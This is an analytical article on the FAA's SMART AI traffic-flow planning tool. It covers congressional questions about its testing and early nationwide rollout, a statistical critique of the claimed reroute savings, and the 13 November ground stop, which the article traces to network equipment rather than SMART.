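Managers without SMART make mistakes too. The FAA says its staff often have to gather essential data from many screens and spreadsheets. If over-reliance on the system caused them to miss five overloads a year, but SMART alerted them to 20 they would otherwise have missed, it would still make traffic safer. Assessing the case for or against human review therefore requires measuring both effects.

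An experiment could provide them. Traffic managers would plan recorded days of traffic, some with SMART and some without, and the researchers would insert errors into a few recommendations and leave some overloads unflagged. The sample would have to be fairly large. If managers caught 12 of 20 inserted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be 36% to 81%, whereas if they caught 60 of 100, it would be about 50% to 70%. Some sessions should be busy, because over-reliance is likely to be worse then.

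Records from live operations are harder to interpret. A 95% acceptance rate, for example, could mean that the recommendations are very good or that local managers rarely question them. The letter asks whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA logs such decisions. Recording the reason for each rejection would at least give engineers a list of suspected errors to investigate.

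### Nationwide use after 50 days

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA announces the contract with Air Space Intelligence |
| 21 September | Limited use begins for flights at Washington's two main airports and Baltimore |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause SMART |
| 13 October | House Democrats request an audit from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress |
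| 10 November | The FAA extends SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres |
| 13 November | A communications failure leads to a nationwide ground stop |
| 24 November | Twenty-four House Democrats ask for proof that the FAA validated SMART |

*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. Others evidently remained, because a week later Beyer was among the six representatives who led the letter of 9 October (Representative Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause*, 2026).

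The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it more widely. Ninety days from the launch was 20 December, but the FAA expanded its use after 50 days. An early expansion can be justified if the operator has set criteria in advance and the results meet them. In their letter, the lawmakers asked what the criteria were, what data the FAA would collect and who would carry out the evaluation. According to both Ryan and Pope, the FAA did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion.

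Even if a trial around Washington succeeds, SMART may not work as well in the rest of the country, because San Francisco has fog, Florida has frequent thunderstorms, and each centre has its own routes and staffing problems. In Europe, extending the system to other regions would count as a change that the provider has to assess.

The lawmakers used much of the letter to request documents. They asked to see a signed safety risk assessment, and to know who had formally decided to put SMART into service and whether the FAA had skipped any review steps. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. If the FAA has this material, publishing it would do more to settle the dispute than describing the system further.

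Another question was whether the Department of Transportation treats SMART as "high-impact" AI. A memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget puts AI used in "traffic control systems" in this category. High-impact systems need testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and sufficient training for operators. The department could argue that SMART isn't high-impact because it plans traffic rather than controlling it, but the letter says the department would then have to record that decision in writing. The European Union will face a similar problem when it decides which flow-management tools count as safety components.

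The FAA's public replies mostly concern SMART's role. The agency says that SMART is a planning layer, that people review its recommendations, and that it does not feed information directly into the control system. These replies rebut the claim that SMART controls aircraft, but they don't establish that its forecasts are accurate. According to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026), the House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had validated SMART before the expansion. They asked for a reply by 30 November and raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. The FAA may have tested SMART, but outsiders cannot judge any tests because the results have not been published.

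The controllers' union said it had not been involved in designing or testing SMART, according to America 2.0's *FAA Outage* (2026), a news tracker that cites the technology site Ars Technica. Beyer had heard that controllers received no training before the launch, while the request for an audit mentions "limited training". These complaints are about how the FAA introduced SMART and do not point to a particular fault in it, but they still matter for safety. Controllers know which reroutes create awkward crossings or extra radio calls, and they have to handle the traffic if a recommendation is wrong.

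### What 180 reroutes can show

When the FAA announced the expansion, it credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights. By the agency's figures, each reroute saved an average of about 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel, for a total of about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons. The 180 reroutes average fewer than four a day, around airports that together handle well over a thousand flights a day.

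The saving depends on what the FAA compared these flights with. Nobody flew the original routes, so their duration has to be estimated. If the alternative was to wait for a storm to pass, for example, the estimate must include the likely length of that wait. Traffic managers also rerouted flights before they had SMART. If they would have saved eight of the ten minutes without it, SMART contributed only two.

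A saving of 80 gallons in 10 minutes is equivalent to 480 gallons an hour, whereas a Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 gallons an hour in cruise. Either many of the flights used smaller aircraft, or part of the time saved was on the ground. ABC News also reports the FAA's example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that SMART shortened by 42 minutes. That journey normally takes less than three hours, so without SMART the flight would probably have faced a long detour or delay. The usual route is also far from Washington, so it is unclear which flights the FAA counted in its results.

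Selection may also inflate the average. Specialists presumably recommend the reroutes with the largest predicted savings, and some of those predictions will be large only because they are wrong, so the real savings tend to be smaller. The reported figures also omit how many recommendations local managers rejected and whether any reroutes delayed other traffic. If each reroute delayed two other flights by three minutes each, the net saving would fall from 10 minutes to four.

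The FAA could measure the benefit by randomly withholding half of the recommendations that had passed review, letting managers handle those flights in the usual way, and comparing the delays in the two groups. If delays have a standard deviation of 15 minutes and the flights are independent, 90 flights in each group would measure the average saving to within about 4.4 minutes, which is precise enough to confirm a 10-minute gain. To include the effect on other traffic, the FAA could switch SMART's recommendations on and off by day and compare total delay, though this would take longer because weather varies so much.

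The time and fuel saved do not measure safety, because a reroute can save 10 minutes and still overload a sector. Even if none of the 180 reroutes had caused harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm would be 3/180, or about 1.7% per reroute. If nationwide use led to 100 reroutes a day, that rate would mean more than one harmful reroute a day on average. The real rate is probably far lower, but the trial cannot establish that.

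The bound is also too low if several flights avoided the same storm, since they shared the same forecast and errors. If all 180 reroutes were on 20 stormy days, and flights on the same day succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 20 trials and the bound rises to about 14%.

The FAA could compare how often sectors receive more traffic than their declared capacity, and how often controllers report an overload, on days with and without SMART's recommendations. This would be better than counting harm to the rerouted flights, which would miss much of the risk because the extra workload falls on the controllers whose airspace those flights enter. Such events are much more common than accidents, so the FAA could learn something useful within months.

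### The ground stop of 13 November

The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* dates the start of the failure to about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the failure affected 17 of the 22 en route centres. Duffy said that radar data and communication with aircraft had become inconsistent. The FAA stopped departures at about 3:54 p.m. and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and the FAA never lost radar or communications completely. By the FAA's count, airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all as a direct result.

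The immediate cause was a flood of messages in the FAA's telecommunications network. Equipment was making roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The FAA's early findings pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its network contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites.

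The companies disagree about why the flood started. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the conversion of a circuit from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the router maker Juniper, says that its device worked as L3Harris had configured it. According to Ryan's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (2026), HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, added that the device was not a router and had an unneeded multicasting feature switched on. L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer for a software change, but Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026) reports that HPE says it is not that manufacturer. The FAA declined to comment on L3Harris's findings. In its own account, dated 15 November, it described the root cause as still under investigation.

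If both companies are right, each product worked as designed and the fault lay in how they interacted. An interaction between products also prolonged the British flight-plan failure of 2023, because the message switch kept resending the plan that had stopped the processing software. US officials at first blamed old equipment and said newly installed digital equipment had kept working. The later findings also implicate new equipment and a recent upgrade. That is awkward for the administration, which is asking Congress for another $50.1 billion for modernisation, according to *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* (Skinner, 2026).

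SMART has no role in any of these accounts. Air Space Intelligence denied that SMART, any of its other products or its integration with the FAA had caused the ground stop. Duffy said the same evening that there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected what happened, because it has no connection to controllers' systems. His claim was too confident, because nobody yet knew the cause, and a cloud-based system that draws on 200 data streams could in principle overload a shared network without sending anything to a controller's screen. The company's denial is also weak evidence, because it had an obvious interest in denying involvement. The main evidence for ruling SMART out is the later findings that the flood came from two sites and ended when L3Harris cut them off.

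The suspicion arose because SMART had gone nationwide three days earlier. Nationwide ground stops are rare, and the previous one was in January 2023, but the timing could still be a coincidence because the FAA is constantly changing its systems. L3Harris alone has helped move thousands of sites from copper to fibre. If the FAA makes 50 notable changes a year at random times, an unrelated failure has about a one in three chance of happening within three days after a change that people could blame.

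SMART and the router in El Dorado were both new, so the timing of the failure did not favour one over the other as the cause. To implicate SMART, investigators would need to identify a way it could have caused the failure, such as a network link it shared with the failed equipment, and find records of unusual traffic on that link beforehand. The evidence would be stronger if the outage stopped when engineers disconnected SMART and returned when they reconnected it.

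The ground stop does raise the question of what happens when SMART itself fails. The House Democrats asked on 24 November what safeguards would keep air traffic control running during an outage. For now, managers could presumably go back to the methods they used before September. This will become harder once FMDS is the command centre's main platform, because an FMDS fault could remove both SMART's recommendations and the data managers need to plan by hand. The FAA would then need a separate source of traffic data, staff who still practise planning without SMART, and an estimate of how much traffic those staff could handle.
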